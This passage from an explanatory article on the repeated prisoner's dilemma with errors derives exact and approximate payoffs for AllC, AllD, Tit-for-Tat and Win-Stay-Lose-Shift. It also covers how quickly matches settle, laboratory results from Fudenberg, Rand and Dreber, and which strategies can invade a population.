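| WSLS–WSLS | 1 − 4ε + 7ε² − 4ε³ | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | 2ε − 5ε² + 4ε³ |

*Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) derives the same shares to study how these four strategies compete in a large population. At least one electronic copy of the paper's table has a sign error. In the AllC–TFT and AllD–TFT rows, one share appears as ε(1 − 2ε − 2ε²), which makes each row add up to 1 − 4ε³ instead of 1. The last term should be +2ε², as it is in the rows for the same pairs in reverse order.

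The WSLS–WSLS row also agrees with a result from Kim and colleagues, who give 2ε − 5ε² + 4ε³ as the share of CC when both players follow the rule D, C, C, D. Swapping cooperation and defection turns this rule into WSLS, so its share of CC should equal the share of DD between two WSLS players.

### The exact payoffs

Multiplying these shares by the payoffs gives the table below. Each entry is the long-run payoff of the player on the left. Here h stands for 2ε(1 − ε), the chance that exactly one of two moves goes wrong.

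| Player | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | (1 − ε)²R + ε(1 − ε)(S + T) + ε²P | ε(1 − ε)(R + P) + (1 − ε)²S + ε²T | (1 − h)[(1 − ε)R + εT] + h[(1 − ε)S + εP] | [(1 − ε)(R + S) + ε(T + P)]/2 |
| AllD | ε(1 − ε)(R + P) + ε²S + (1 − ε)²T | ε²R + ε(1 − ε)(S + T) + (1 − ε)²P | h[εR + (1 − ε)T] + (1 − h)[εS + (1 − ε)P] | [ε(R + S) + (1 − ε)(T + P)]/2 |
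| TFT | (1 − h)[(1 − ε)R + εS] + h[(1 − ε)T + εP] | h[εR + (1 − ε)S] + (1 − h)[εT + (1 − ε)P] | (R + S + T + P)/4 | (R + S + T + P)/4 |
| WSLS | [(1 − ε)(R + T) + ε(S + P)]/2 | [ε(R + T) + (1 − ε)(S + P)]/2 | (R + S + T + P)/4 | (1 − 4ε + 7ε² − 4ε³)R + ε(1 − ε)(S + T) + (2ε − 5ε² + 4ε³)P |

With Axelrod's payoffs, the entry for two WSLS players becomes 3 − 5ε + 11ε² − 8ε³.

The calculation is simpler in the donation game, where a player gains b whenever the other cooperates and loses c whenever it cooperates itself. Its long-run payoff is therefore b times the other's cooperation rate minus c times its own. This is true even for two WSLS players, because it doesn't matter how often both cooperate in the same round.

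| Player | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | (b − c)(1 − ε) | bε − c(1 − ε) | b(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) − c(1 − ε) | b/2 − c(1 − ε) |
| AllD | b(1 − ε) − cε | (b − c)ε | 2bε(1 − ε) − cε | b/2 − cε |
| TFT | b(1 − ε) − c(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) | bε − 2cε(1 − ε) | (b − c)/2 | (b − c)/2 |
| WSLS | b(1 − ε) − c/2 | bε − c/2 | (b − c)/2 | (b − c)(1 − 3ε + 6ε² − 4ε³) |

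These entries match the payoff table of You and colleagues, except for the same sign error in the copy's entry for TFT against AllC.

Some papers rescale the donation game. Baek and colleagues, for example, set b to 1 and add c to every payoff to avoid negative numbers. Because the shares of the four outcomes add up to 1, adding c to every payoff raises every entry in the table by c and leaves the differences between strategies unchanged.

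### The approximation for rare errors

Imhof and colleagues published a simpler matrix for general payoffs, which leaves out all terms in ε² and higher powers.

| Player | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | R − ε(2R − S − T) | S + ε(R + P − 2S) | R − ε(3R − T − 2S) | (R + S)/2 + ε(T + P − R − S)/2 |
| AllD | T − ε(2T − R − P) | P + ε(S + T − 2P) | P + ε(S + 2T − 3P) | (P + T)/2 + ε(R + S − T − P)/2 |
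| TFT | R + ε(2T + S − 3R) | P + ε(T + 2S − 3P) | (R + S + T + P)/4 | (R + S + T + P)/4 |
| WSLS | (R + T)/2 + ε(S + P − R − T)/2 | (P + S)/2 + ε(R + T − S − P)/2 | (R + S + T + P)/4 | R + ε(T + 2P + S − 4R) |

Dropping the terms in ε² and higher from the exact table gives the same sixteen entries as the matrix. For TFT against AllC, the share of CC, 1 − 3ε + 4ε² − 2ε³, becomes 1 − 3ε. The shares of CD and DC become ε and 2ε, and DD drops out because its lowest-order term is 2ε². The payoff is then (1 − 3ε)R + εS + 2εT.

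Seven entries are exact at every error rate because they have no higher powers of the error rate to drop. These are the three entries with (R + S + T + P)/4 and the four for WSLS against AllC or AllD, in either order. In the donation game, the four entries for AllC and AllD against themselves and each other are also exact.

When errors are rare, the other entries are accurate enough for most purposes. Bladon and colleagues use the matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1 and error rates of up to 0.01. At an error rate of 0.01, the matrix's payoff for two WSLS players is only about 0.001 too low.

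### Rare errors are different from no errors

The formulas apply to any ε above 0, however small. Setting ε to 0 can give the wrong answer for players who never make mistakes.

Without errors, any two of these strategies playing each other eventually repeat the same loop of outcomes, and some pairs have more than one possible loop. Yi and colleagues point out that errors can move such a pair from one loop to another, so its long-run payoff is an average over all its loops.

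Three of the ten pairs have more than one loop: TFT–TFT, TFT–WSLS and WSLS–AllC. If both players start by cooperating and make no errors, each of these pairs stays in CC, but rare errors greatly change the payoffs.

| Pair | Payoffs with no errors | Long-run payoffs as ε approaches 0 | The same with Axelrod's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT–TFT | R each | (R + S + T + P)/4 each | 2.25 each instead of 3 |
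| TFT–WSLS | R each | (R + S + T + P)/4 each | 2.25 each instead of 3 |
| WSLS–AllC | R each | (R + T)/2 for WSLS, (R + S)/2 for AllC | 4 and 1.5 instead of 3 each |

The formulas fail at ε = 0 because the equations no longer determine a cooperation rate. For two TFT players, for example, they reduce to x = y, which is true whenever both players cooperate equally often. The other seven pairs have only one loop each, and their payoffs with rare errors are close to their payoffs with none.

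## How do the payoffs change as errors become more common?

With Axelrod's payoffs, a 1% error rate leaves most of the sixteen long-run payoffs close to their error-free values but changes five greatly. The table gives the payoffs from the exact formulas, rounded to three decimals. For ε = 0, TFT and WSLS players cooperate on the first move.

| Player | Opponent | ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
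|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | AllC | 3 | 2.990 | 2.948 | 2.890 | 2.688 | 2.25 |
| AllC | AllD | 0 | 0.040 | 0.203 | 0.410 | 1.063 | 2.25 |
| AllC | TFT | 3 | 2.960 | 2.810 | 2.642 | 2.281 | 2.25 |
| AllC | WSLS | 3 | 1.515 | 1.575 | 1.650 | 1.875 | 2.25 |
| AllD | AllC | 5 | 4.940 | 4.703 | 4.410 | 3.563 | 2.25 |
| AllD | AllD | 1 | 1.030 | 1.148 | 1.290 | 1.688 | 2.25 |
| AllD | TFT | 1 | 1.069 | 1.325 | 1.602 | 2.156 | 2.25 |
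| AllD | WSLS | 3 | 2.985 | 2.925 | 2.850 | 2.625 | 2.25 |
| TFT | AllC | 3 | 3.009 | 3.035 | 3.042 | 2.906 | 2.25 |
| TFT | AllD | 1 | 1.020 | 1.100 | 1.202 | 1.531 | 2.25 |
| TFT | TFT | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| TFT | WSLS | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | AllC | 3 | 3.965 | 3.825 | 3.650 | 3.125 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | AllD | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.675 | 0.850 | 1.375 | 2.25 |
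| WSLS | TFT | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | WSLS | 3 | 2.951 | 2.777 | 2.602 | 2.313 | 2.25 |

The last column is the same for every strategy because every move is a coin toss at ε = 0.5, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. This is less than two cooperators earn without errors but more than twice what two defectors earn without them, and errors help a pair of AllD players at every rate up to one half.

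### The payoffs that jump

Five entries change abruptly as soon as ε exceeds 0. They belong to TFT–TFT, TFT–WSLS and WSLS–AllC, the three pairings with more than one possible loop of outcomes. This table shows how the loops combine into the long-run average when errors are very rare.

| Pairing | Loop | Payoff in the loop | Share of rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT–TFT | steady CC | 3 each | 1/4 | 2.25 each |
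| | alternating CD and DC | 2.5 each | 1/2 | |
| | steady DD | 1 each | 1/4 | |
| TFT–WSLS | steady CC | 3 each | 1/4 | 2.25 each |
| | cycle of CD, DD and DC | 2 each | 3/4 | |
| WSLS–AllC | steady CC | 3 each | 1/2 | 4 for WSLS, 1.5 for AllC |
| | WSLS exploits AllC | 5 for WSLS, 0 for AllC | 1/2 | |

Making errors even rarer doesn't reduce the damage, because it lengthens the time spent in every loop by the same factor. Suppose two TFT players start by cooperating and each errs once in a million moves on average. They will cooperate for about 500,000 rounds on average before the first error, but their long-run payoff is still 2.25 a round, because the initial cooperation doesn't affect the average over an endless match. In a match of a few hundred rounds, the same players would almost certainly earn 3 a round.

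The direction of each jump doesn't depend on Axelrod's numbers. In TFT–TFT and TFT–WSLS, each player loses (3R − T − S − P)/4, which is positive because 2R > T + S and R > P. When WSLS meets AllC, WSLS gains (T − R)/2 and AllC loses (R − S)/2.

The payoffs for two AllC players or two WSLS players have no such jump. Among the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists only three that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves as the error rate approaches zero: AllC, WSLS and a rule that defects only after mutual defection.

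### How fast the other payoffs change

The other eleven payoffs change smoothly from their error-free values. For small ε, every payoff is nearly linear in ε. Putting Axelrod's numbers into the matrix of Imhof and colleagues gives the following.

| Player | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT | against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3 − ε | 4ε | 3 − 4ε | 1.5 + 1.5ε |
| AllD | 5 − 6ε | 1 + 3ε | 1 + 7ε | 3 − 1.5ε |
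| TFT | 3 + ε | 1 + 2ε | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | 4 − 3.5ε | 0.5 + 3.5ε | 2.25 | 3 − 5ε |

Each slope is the sum of the effects of one slip by each player. When two AllC players meet, a player gains 2 by slipping (earning 5 instead of 3) and loses 3 when the other player slips (earning 0 instead of 3). Each kind of slip happens in a fraction ε of rounds, so the net loss is ε per round.

Two WSLS players each lose ε in the rounds with errors, as two AllC players do, and another 4ε in the rounds of mutual defection that follow. Rare errors therefore lower a WSLS pair's payoffs five times as much as an AllC pair's.

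Payoffs against AllD rise with ε because AllD sometimes cooperates by accident.

| Player facing AllD | Effect of a slip by AllD | Effect of the player's own slip | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | earns 3 instead of 0: +3 | earns 1 instead of 0: +1 | +4 |
| AllD | earns 5 instead of 1: +4 | earns 0 instead of 1: −1 | +3 |
| TFT | +4, then −1 for cooperating in the next round | −1 | +2 |
| WSLS | +3 or +4, depending on its move: +3.5 on average | no lasting effect: 0 | +3.5 |

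TFT gains least because it responds to an accidental cooperation by cooperating in the next round, when AllD has gone back to defecting. AllD gains 4 points from that response and another 4 whenever TFT cooperates by accident. It loses 1 point when it cooperates by accident itself, so its payoff against TFT has a slope of 7, the steepest rise in the table.

TFT's payoff against AllC is unusual because it first rises from 3 as errors become more common. TFT gains 2 from its own slip. When AllC slips, TFT loses 3 but recovers 2 by defecting in the next round, so the two slips together leave it 1 ahead. Its payoff peaks at about 3.043 when ε is near 0.087 and then falls. AllC loses about 4ε when ε is small.

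At higher error rates, the straight-line approximations become inaccurate because mistakes overlap. For two WSLS players at ε = 0.1, the line gives 2.5, but the exact payoff is 2.602. A second mistake often falls in a round that the first has already disrupted, so it does less damage than it would during steady cooperation.

With Axelrod's payoffs, the exact payoff of a WSLS pair is

2.25 + u²(u − 1/4), where u = 1 − 2ε.

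This falls below 2.25 when u is less than 1/4, or equivalently when ε is between 3/8 and 1/2. Two WSLS players still cooperate slightly more than half the time in this range, but they also make the same move as each other more often than chance. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player earns 2 on average from CC and DD, compared with 2.5 from CD and DC, so matching more often lowers their average payoff, though never below about 2.247. The donation game has no such shortfall because the two averages are equal.

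### Which strategy does best against each opponent

At ε = 0.01, the four strategies rank as follows.

| Opponent | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | AllD, 4.940 | WSLS, 3.965 | TFT, 3.009 | AllC, 2.990 |
| AllD | AllD, 1.030 | TFT, 1.020 | WSLS, 0.535 | AllC, 0.040 |
| TFT | AllC, 2.960 | TFT and WSLS, 2.250 (tied) | – | AllD, 1.069 |
| WSLS | AllD, 2.985 | WSLS, 2.951 | TFT, 2.250 | AllC, 1.515 |

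Against AllC and AllD, strategies that defect more often earn more. These opponents don't react to the other player's moves, so each defection raises the player's payoff in that round without lowering it later. WSLS cooperates half the time against both. TFT nearly always cooperates with AllC and almost never with AllD, so TFT and WSLS change places between the first two rows. Both rankings hold in every prisoner's dilemma and at every error rate between 0 and 0.5.

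Against TFT, the order is reversed and AllC earns more than AllD, since TFT returns each defection one round later. AllC also does better against TFT than TFT does, because an AllC player never retaliates after an error, while a second TFT player keeps the retaliation going. Kim and colleagues likewise found that AllC is the best reply to TFT when they compared deterministic memory-one strategies in the donation game, though AllD is the best reply to AllC.

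This advantage disappears when errors are very common. With Axelrod's payoffs, AllC earns more than 2.25 against TFT only if ε is below about 0.27, and AllD earns more than 2.25 once ε is above about 0.30. In the donation game, the whole order reverses at a single point, u = c/b. With more errors than that, TFT returns cooperation too unreliably to make up for the cost of cooperating.

WSLS is the only opponent against which the top-scoring strategy depends closely on the payoffs. An AllD player facing WSLS alternates between T and P, which with Axelrod's payoffs averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as steady cooperation. Errors break the tie in favor of AllD, which loses 1.5ε, while WSLS against itself loses 5ε. AllD stays slightly ahead at every error rate below one half. If T were 4 instead of 5, AllD would earn only 2.49 against WSLS at ε = 0.01, and WSLS would earn 2.94. Axelrod's payoffs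 therefore lie on the boundary, and any claim about whether AllD is the best reply to WSLS should state the payoffs.

At ε = 0.01, TFT does better than WSLS against only one of the four opponents, AllD, where it earns 0.485 more. The two tie against TFT, while WSLS earns 0.956 more against AllC and 0.701 more against WSLS. With Axelrod's payoffs, the advantage of WSLS against itself becomes a very small deficit above ε = 3/8, but the other two differences keep their sign until the payoffs meet at ε = 0.5.

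Yi and colleagues propose three tests of a successful strategy. It should earn close to R against its copy when errors are rare. It should earn clearly more than AllC when the two play each other, so that unconditional cooperators cannot replace it. No opponent should be able to exploit it repeatedly. WSLS passes the first two tests but fails the third, since AllD earns 2.985 against it while it earns 0.535. TFT passes only the third. It fails the second because its score differs from AllC's by just 0.049 when they play each other, and the gap vanishes as errors become rarer. AllD passes the second and third tests, while AllC passes only the first. Yi and colleagues found that no deterministic strategy with a memory of at most one round passes all three.

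### A round robin among the four

Suppose there are equal numbers of AllC, AllD, TFT and WSLS players, and each player meets all four types equally often, including its own. A player's overall score is then the average of its four payoffs.

| Player | ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2.250 | 1.876 | 1.884 | 1.898 | 1.977 |
| AllD | 2.500 | 2.506 | 2.525 | 2.538 | 2.508 |
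| TFT | 2.500 | 2.132 | 2.159 | 2.186 | 2.234 |
| WSLS | 2.375 | 2.425 | 2.382 | 2.338 | 2.266 |

Without errors, TFT and AllD tie for first place. WSLS is slightly behind because it earns 0.5 against AllD, while TFT earns 1, and the two earn the same against every other strategy.

With a 1% error rate, TFT falls from a tie for first place to a distant third. Its payoff falls by 0.75 against both its copy and WSLS, and it gains almost nothing against the other two strategies. WSLS also loses 0.75 against TFT, but it gains 0.965 by exploiting AllC, so its average rises a little. Its lead over TFT therefore comes partly from correcting mistakes against its own copy, but more from exploiting AllC, which never retaliates.

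AllD wins with errors, but this result depends heavily on which strategies are included and on the payoffs. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed data from Axelrod's first tournament, along with more recent data, and concluded that TFT's success depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion for success and the payoffs. The small round robin is just as sensitive to such choices, as removing AllC or lowering T from 5 to 4 shows.

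| Round robin | ε | AllC | AllD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, T = 5 | 0 | 2.250 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.375 |
| All four, T = 5 | 0.01 | 1.876 | 2.506 | 2.132 | 2.425 |
| Without AllC, T = 5 | 0 | – | 1.667 | 2.333 | 2.167 |
| Without AllC, T = 5 | 0.01 | – | 1.695 | 1.840 | 1.912 |
| All four, T = 4 | 0 | 2.250 | 2.125 | 2.500 | 2.375 |
| All four, T = 4 | 0.01 | 1.870 | 2.130 | 2.000 | 2.235 |

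Either change alone puts WSLS first at ε = 0.01. Without AllC, AllD falls from first to last because it has no opponent left that it can exploit in every round. In all three fields, TFT scores higher than WSLS without errors and lower with them.

With Axelrod's payoffs and ε = 0.01, TFT outscores WSLS when the number of AllD opponents exceeds about twice the number of AllC opponents plus 1.45 times the number of WSLS opponents. For example, if 70% of opponents play AllD and 10% play each of the other strategies, TFT averages 1.46 and WSLS 1.29, though AllD does better than both, at 1.62.

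## How many rounds does the long run take?

With Axelrod's payoffs, two TFT players who both open with cooperation earn close to 3 a round at first. Their average then falls towards 2.25, but a match can end long before the average gets that low. How fast a pair approaches its long-run payoff depends on how many past slips still affect the current move.

### How quickly each pair settles

A TFT player's move in round t copies the other player's move in round t − 1, which copied the first player's move in round t − 2, and so on back to the opening. A slip in any round of this chain reverses everything after it, so exactly t slips matter, one per round. Both players open by intending to cooperate, so the player cooperates in round t if an even number of those slips occurred. The probability of that is

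(1 + uᵗ)/2, where u = 1 − 2ε.

When ε is small, uᵗ is close to e^(−2εt). The cooperation rate's distance from one half therefore shrinks to about 37% of its starting value in 1/(2ε) rounds, which is 50 rounds at ε = 0.01.

The two players' moves in a round are independent, so with Axelrod's payoffs each player's expected payoff in round t is 2.25 + uᵗ − u²ᵗ/4. The table shows how this payoff changes with t at ε = 0.01.

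| Round | Chance that a TFT player cooperates | Payoff in that round | Average payoff so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 2.990 | 2.990 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 2.900 | 2.945 |
| 50 | 68.2% | 2.581 | 2.768 |
| 100 | 56.6% | 2.378 | 2.615 |
| 151 | 52.4% | 2.297 | 2.519 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 2.250 | 2.293 |

The average payoff falls much more slowly than the payoff in the current round because it still includes the early rounds, when payoffs were higher. Those rounds give each player about 43 extra points in total, so the average after n rounds is about 2.25 + 43/n once n is in the hundreds. The average takes roughly 860 rounds to come within 0.05 of the long-run payoff.

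Two WSLS players reach their long-run behaviour almost at once, because each player's move depends on only three possible slips, all from the current or previous round. The four outcomes have their long-run probabilities from round 2 onwards if both players open with the same intention, and from round 3 onwards if they don't.

Against AllC, a WSLS player's move in round t depends on 2t − 1 possible slips, its own in rounds 1 to t and AllC's in rounds 1 to t − 1. The WSLS player cooperates with probability (1 + u²ᵗ⁻¹)/2. This probability falls from nearly 1 towards one half over about 1/(4ε) rounds, or 25 rounds at ε = 0.01, as WSLS starts exploiting AllC in more matches.

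The same count works for the other pairs.

| Pair | Slips that affect a move | Time to settle | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT–TFT | one more each round | 1/(2ε) | 50 rounds |
| TFT–WSLS | four more every three rounds | 3/(8ε) | about 38 rounds |
| WSLS against AllC or AllD | two more each round | 1/(4ε) | 25 rounds |
| WSLS–WSLS | three | settled in round 2 | round 2 |
| TFT against AllC or AllD | at most two | settled in round 2 | round 2 |
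| AllC and AllD against themselves or each other | one | settled in round 1 | round 1 |

Against AllD, WSLS at first alternates predictably between cooperation and defection, and slips gradually scramble this pattern. Its average payoff is close to the long-run value well before the pattern is scrambled, because the alternation already makes it cooperate about half the time.

### A match of 151 rounds

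Axelrod's second tournament gives a realistic match length. Its rules set a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, which makes the median length 200 rounds. Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. The published account lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308), but Knight and colleagues infer from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

The table compares what the slowly converging pairs and a WSLS pair would earn in a 151-round match with a 1% error rate.

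| Pair | No errors | Average over 151 rounds | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT–TFT | 3 each | 2.52 each | 2.25 each |
| TFT–WSLS | 3 each | 2.43 each | 2.25 each |
| WSLS–AllC | 3 each | 3.80 for WSLS, 1.76 for AllC | 3.97 for WSLS, 1.52 for AllC |
| WSLS–WSLS | 3 each | 2.95 each | 2.95 each |

A TFT pair makes about three errors in such a match, and loses nearly two thirds as much per round as it would in the long run. The WSLS pair leads by 0.43 a round, compared with 0.70 in the long run. Across Axelrod's five match lengths, the TFT pair's average payoff per round would range from 2.72 in the shortest match to 2.39 in the longest.

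A pair of TFT players outscores a pair of WSLS players in very short matches. When errors are rare, each TFT player earns about 3 − εt in round t, while each WSLS player earns about 3 − 5ε in every round after the first. TFT therefore earns more in rounds 2 to 4 and less from round 6 on. At ε = 0.01, the TFT pair has the higher total in matches of two to seven rounds, the totals are nearly equal at eight, and the WSLS pair leads in longer matches. In the donation game, the WSLS pair takes the lead at five rounds.

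### Games that end at random

Experimenters usually let a game continue with a fixed probability w after each round, so that no round is known to be the last. Round t then takes place with probability wᵗ⁻¹, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). Dividing the expected number of cooperative moves by the expected number of rounds gives TFT's average cooperation rate against itself:

½ [1 + u(1 − w)/(1 − wu)].

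For two WSLS players the rate is ½ [1 + (1 − w)u + wu³], since round 1 involves one slip and every later round involves three. Economists read w as a discount factor, which measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one. The formulas stay the same under that reading.

In the donation game, each player's average payoff is (b − c) times the cooperation rate. With w = 7/8, games last eight rounds on average. At an error rate of 1/16, two TFT players cooperate 73.3% of the time and two WSLS players 84.8%. If the error rate doubles to 1/8, they cooperate 63.6% and 73.1% of the time.

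### Why the order of the limits matters

When errors are very rare and the match is very long, what two TFT players earn depends on which limit we take first. If we fix the length of the match and let ε shrink to zero, u goes to 1, the players always cooperate and each earns R. If we fix ε and let the match grow without limit, they cooperate half the time and each earns (T + R + P + S)/4, however small ε is. This is why the long-run payoff jumps at zero error.

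Which answer is closer depends on m, the average number of errors the two players make per match, which equals 2ε times the expected number of rounds. When ε is small and matches are long, m alone determines how often two TFT players cooperate.

| Average errors per match (m) | Cooperation, fixed length | Cooperation, random length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 66% | 63% |
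| 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The first column of rates is ½[1 + (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/m] and the second is ½[1 + 1/(1 + m)]. Random lengths give lower rates because a few long games contain a large share of the rounds, and most of the damage happens late in a game.

As Yi and colleagues note, players take on the order of 1/ε rounds to escape from a loop of outcomes. The average payoff in a much shorter match mostly reflects how the match began, while in a much longer one it reflects the stationary distribution. For two WSLS players, the average payoff approaches R whether ε goes to zero first or the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

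### How people play short games with errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play the donation game with errors in a laboratory at Harvard. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. A computer reversed each intended move with a known probability, which was 1/8 in the four main treatments and 1/16 or 0 in two controls. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's actual move. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the other player 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that. Each person played about ten games against different partners, and the analysis uses the last four, after players had some time to learn.

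At an error rate of 1/8, a pair makes two errors per game on average. The long-run payoffs would therefore predict any player's score poorly, but errors are frequent enough to show how people respond to them.

To estimate what share of people used each of twenty candidate strategies, the researchers found the shares that made the observed moves most likely. A strategy is "lenient" if it does not punish the first defection. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row. The lenient group also includes AllC and versions of Grim that wait for two or three rounds with a defection before defecting permanently.

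| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | TFT | Lenient strategies | AllD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 19% | 18% | 29% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 6% | 62% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 9% | 60% | 14% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 7% | 63% | 23% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 4% | 82% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 14% | 40% | 7% |

WSLS is missing from the table because almost nobody seems to have used it. Its estimated share was 0 in five treatments and 2% in the sixth, which is not distinguishable from 0. The method can miss a strategy that fewer than about 5% of people use, so it may have missed a few WSLS players.

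This is a failure for the theory, since two WSLS players are in equilibrium in this game at b/c = 4. Fudenberg and colleagues had guessed that people would find it odd to cooperate after both players had defected. An earlier experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had seemed to support WSLS, because people rarely went back to cooperating after defecting against a cooperator. But those people also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, and Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this looks more like Grim.

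People who avoided WSLS also did not earn less as a result. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each strategy's earnings per game against the mix of strategies that people used at an error rate of 1/8.

| b/c | TFT | WSLS | Tit-for-two-tats | AllD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.40 | 0.72 | 1.53 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 8.71 | 6.34 | 8.69 | 8.53 |
| 2.5 | 14.64 | 12.05 | 14.65 | 11.33 |
| 4 | 29.01 | 25.36 | 29.67 | 21.04 |

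TFT beats WSLS in all four rows. At b/c = 4, two WSLS players would earn about 35 points each per game and two TFT players about 31, but a WSLS player in this population would rarely meet another. Many people played AllD, and WSLS cooperates with AllD every other round.

Errors made people more lenient. At b/c = 4, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42% of cases without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. A moderate error rate did not reduce cooperation, which was 78% without errors and 82% at 1/16, a difference within chance. Cooperation clearly fell only at 1/8. Of the four strategies here, only AllC is this lenient, because the others would need a longer memory. Strategies that look back at most one round accounted for 76% of people across several experiments without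 errors, compared with 33% in the games with errors.

A follow-up suggests that people used the extra memory to work out what their partners had meant to do. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, kept the error rate at 1/8 but showed players each other's intended moves as well as the actual ones. Cooperation rose from 59% to 75% at b/c = 4 and from 32% to 60% at b/c = 1.5. These rates were similar to or higher than those in games without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, people's next move matched the intended one 82% of the time, and their strategies became simpler again.

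### TFT or Payback?

Even the modest share of TFT players in these estimates may be too high. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data from the 2012 experiment with one more candidate strategy, called Payback. If one Payback player defects alone, the other defects in return while the first cooperates to make up for it, and then both cooperate again. The outcomes from the slip onward are CD, DC, CC. A TFT pair also starts with CD and DC but then keeps alternating between them.

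When Bigoni and colleagues added Payback to the eleven strategies supported in the original study, its estimated share was between 7% and 17% in every treatment. TFT's estimated share fell to zero in four of the six treatments and to 4% in another. It stayed substantial only at b/c = 1.5, where it was 14%.

TFT and Payback are hard to tell apart in games of about eight rounds. Both respond the same way to a partner's lone defection during cooperation, and they differ mainly in what a player does after being punished for their own slip or after both players defect. A model with only AllC, AllD, Grim and TFT fitted the data about as well as one with Payback in place of TFT. The reanalysis therefore gives more reason to doubt that people play TFT than to conclude that they play Payback.

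Payback has a better theoretical case. At b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/16, two Payback players would earn 42.9 points each per game, compared with 35.2 for two TFT players and, by the formula above, 40.7 for two WSLS players. Bigoni and colleagues also show that two Payback players are in equilibrium in all six treatments, including at b/c = 1.5, where Fudenberg and colleagues had stated that AllD was the only equilibrium. At that ratio, Payback is an equilibrium only if the continuation probability is at least 0.85, and the experiment used 0.875.

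The reanalysis still left WSLS out of the candidate strategies, so it gives no new reason to think that people use it. Experiments that ask people to specify their strategies directly don't give one either. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that most people chose partly random strategies at first, but moved over time towards TFT, Grim and AllD.

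## Which of the four strategies spreads in a population?

The laboratory players chose their own strategies, and almost none of them chose WSLS. In evolutionary models, players who earn more have more offspring or imitators, so their strategies become more common over many generations. This changes which strategies everyone meets, and therefore what each strategy earns. In many of these models, WSLS does far better than it did in the laboratory.

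### Who can invade whom?

Suppose nearly everyone in a large population plays one strategy and a few newcomers play another. Everyone then plays almost entirely against residents, so the newcomers spread if they earn more against residents than residents earn against each other, and die out if they earn less. If the two payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on how each strategy does against the newcomers.

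Subtracting entries in the exact payoff table for the donation game gives each newcomer's advantage. As before, u = 1 − 2ε.

| Residents | AllC arrives | AllD arrives | TFT arrives | WSLS arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | – | cu | εcu | cu/2 |
| AllD | −cu | – | −εcu | −cu/2 |
| TFT | u(bu − c)/2 | −u(bu − c)/2 | – | 0 |
| WSLS | −u[(b − c)u² + c]/2 | −u[(b − c)u² − c]/2 | −u³(b − c)/2 | – |

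All three other strategies can invade AllC, and none of them can invade AllD when it is nearly universal. AllC and TFT can never invade WSLS. AllD can't either if (b − c)u² is greater than c, which is the same as

b/c > 1 + 1/u².

An equivalent formula from You et al. gives the point at which a population of WSLS players stops being stable. To keep the population stable, the ratio must exceed about 2.04 at ε = 0.01, 2.56 at ε = 0.1 and 5 at ε = 0.25.

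When errors are rare, an AllD player alternates between earning T and P against WSLS, so WSLS resists AllD if 2R > T + P. In the donation game, this condition becomes b/c > 2.

Axelrod's payoffs lie exactly on this boundary, where any small error rate lets AllD invade WSLS. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a 1% error rate, WSLS resists AllD only if T is below about 4.93.

TFT can never keep out both AllD and AllC. Each time a player cooperates with a TFT player, it loses c and raises its expected benefit in the next round by bu. If bu is greater than c, AllC does better against TFT than TFT does against itself, and AllD does worse, so TFT resists AllD but AllC can invade. This happens when b/c > 1/u, which is only about 1.02 at ε = 0.01. If bu is less than c, the reverse is true.

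AllC doesn't quite eliminate TFT, because a TFT player gains εcu against AllC by retaliating against accidental defections. With b/c = 3 and ε = 0.01, the two can coexist at about 99% AllC and 1% TFT. AllD can easily invade that population.

A lone WSLS player among TFT players earns the same as they do. When there are two or more WSLS players, they earn more in their matches with each other, so selection favors WSLS.

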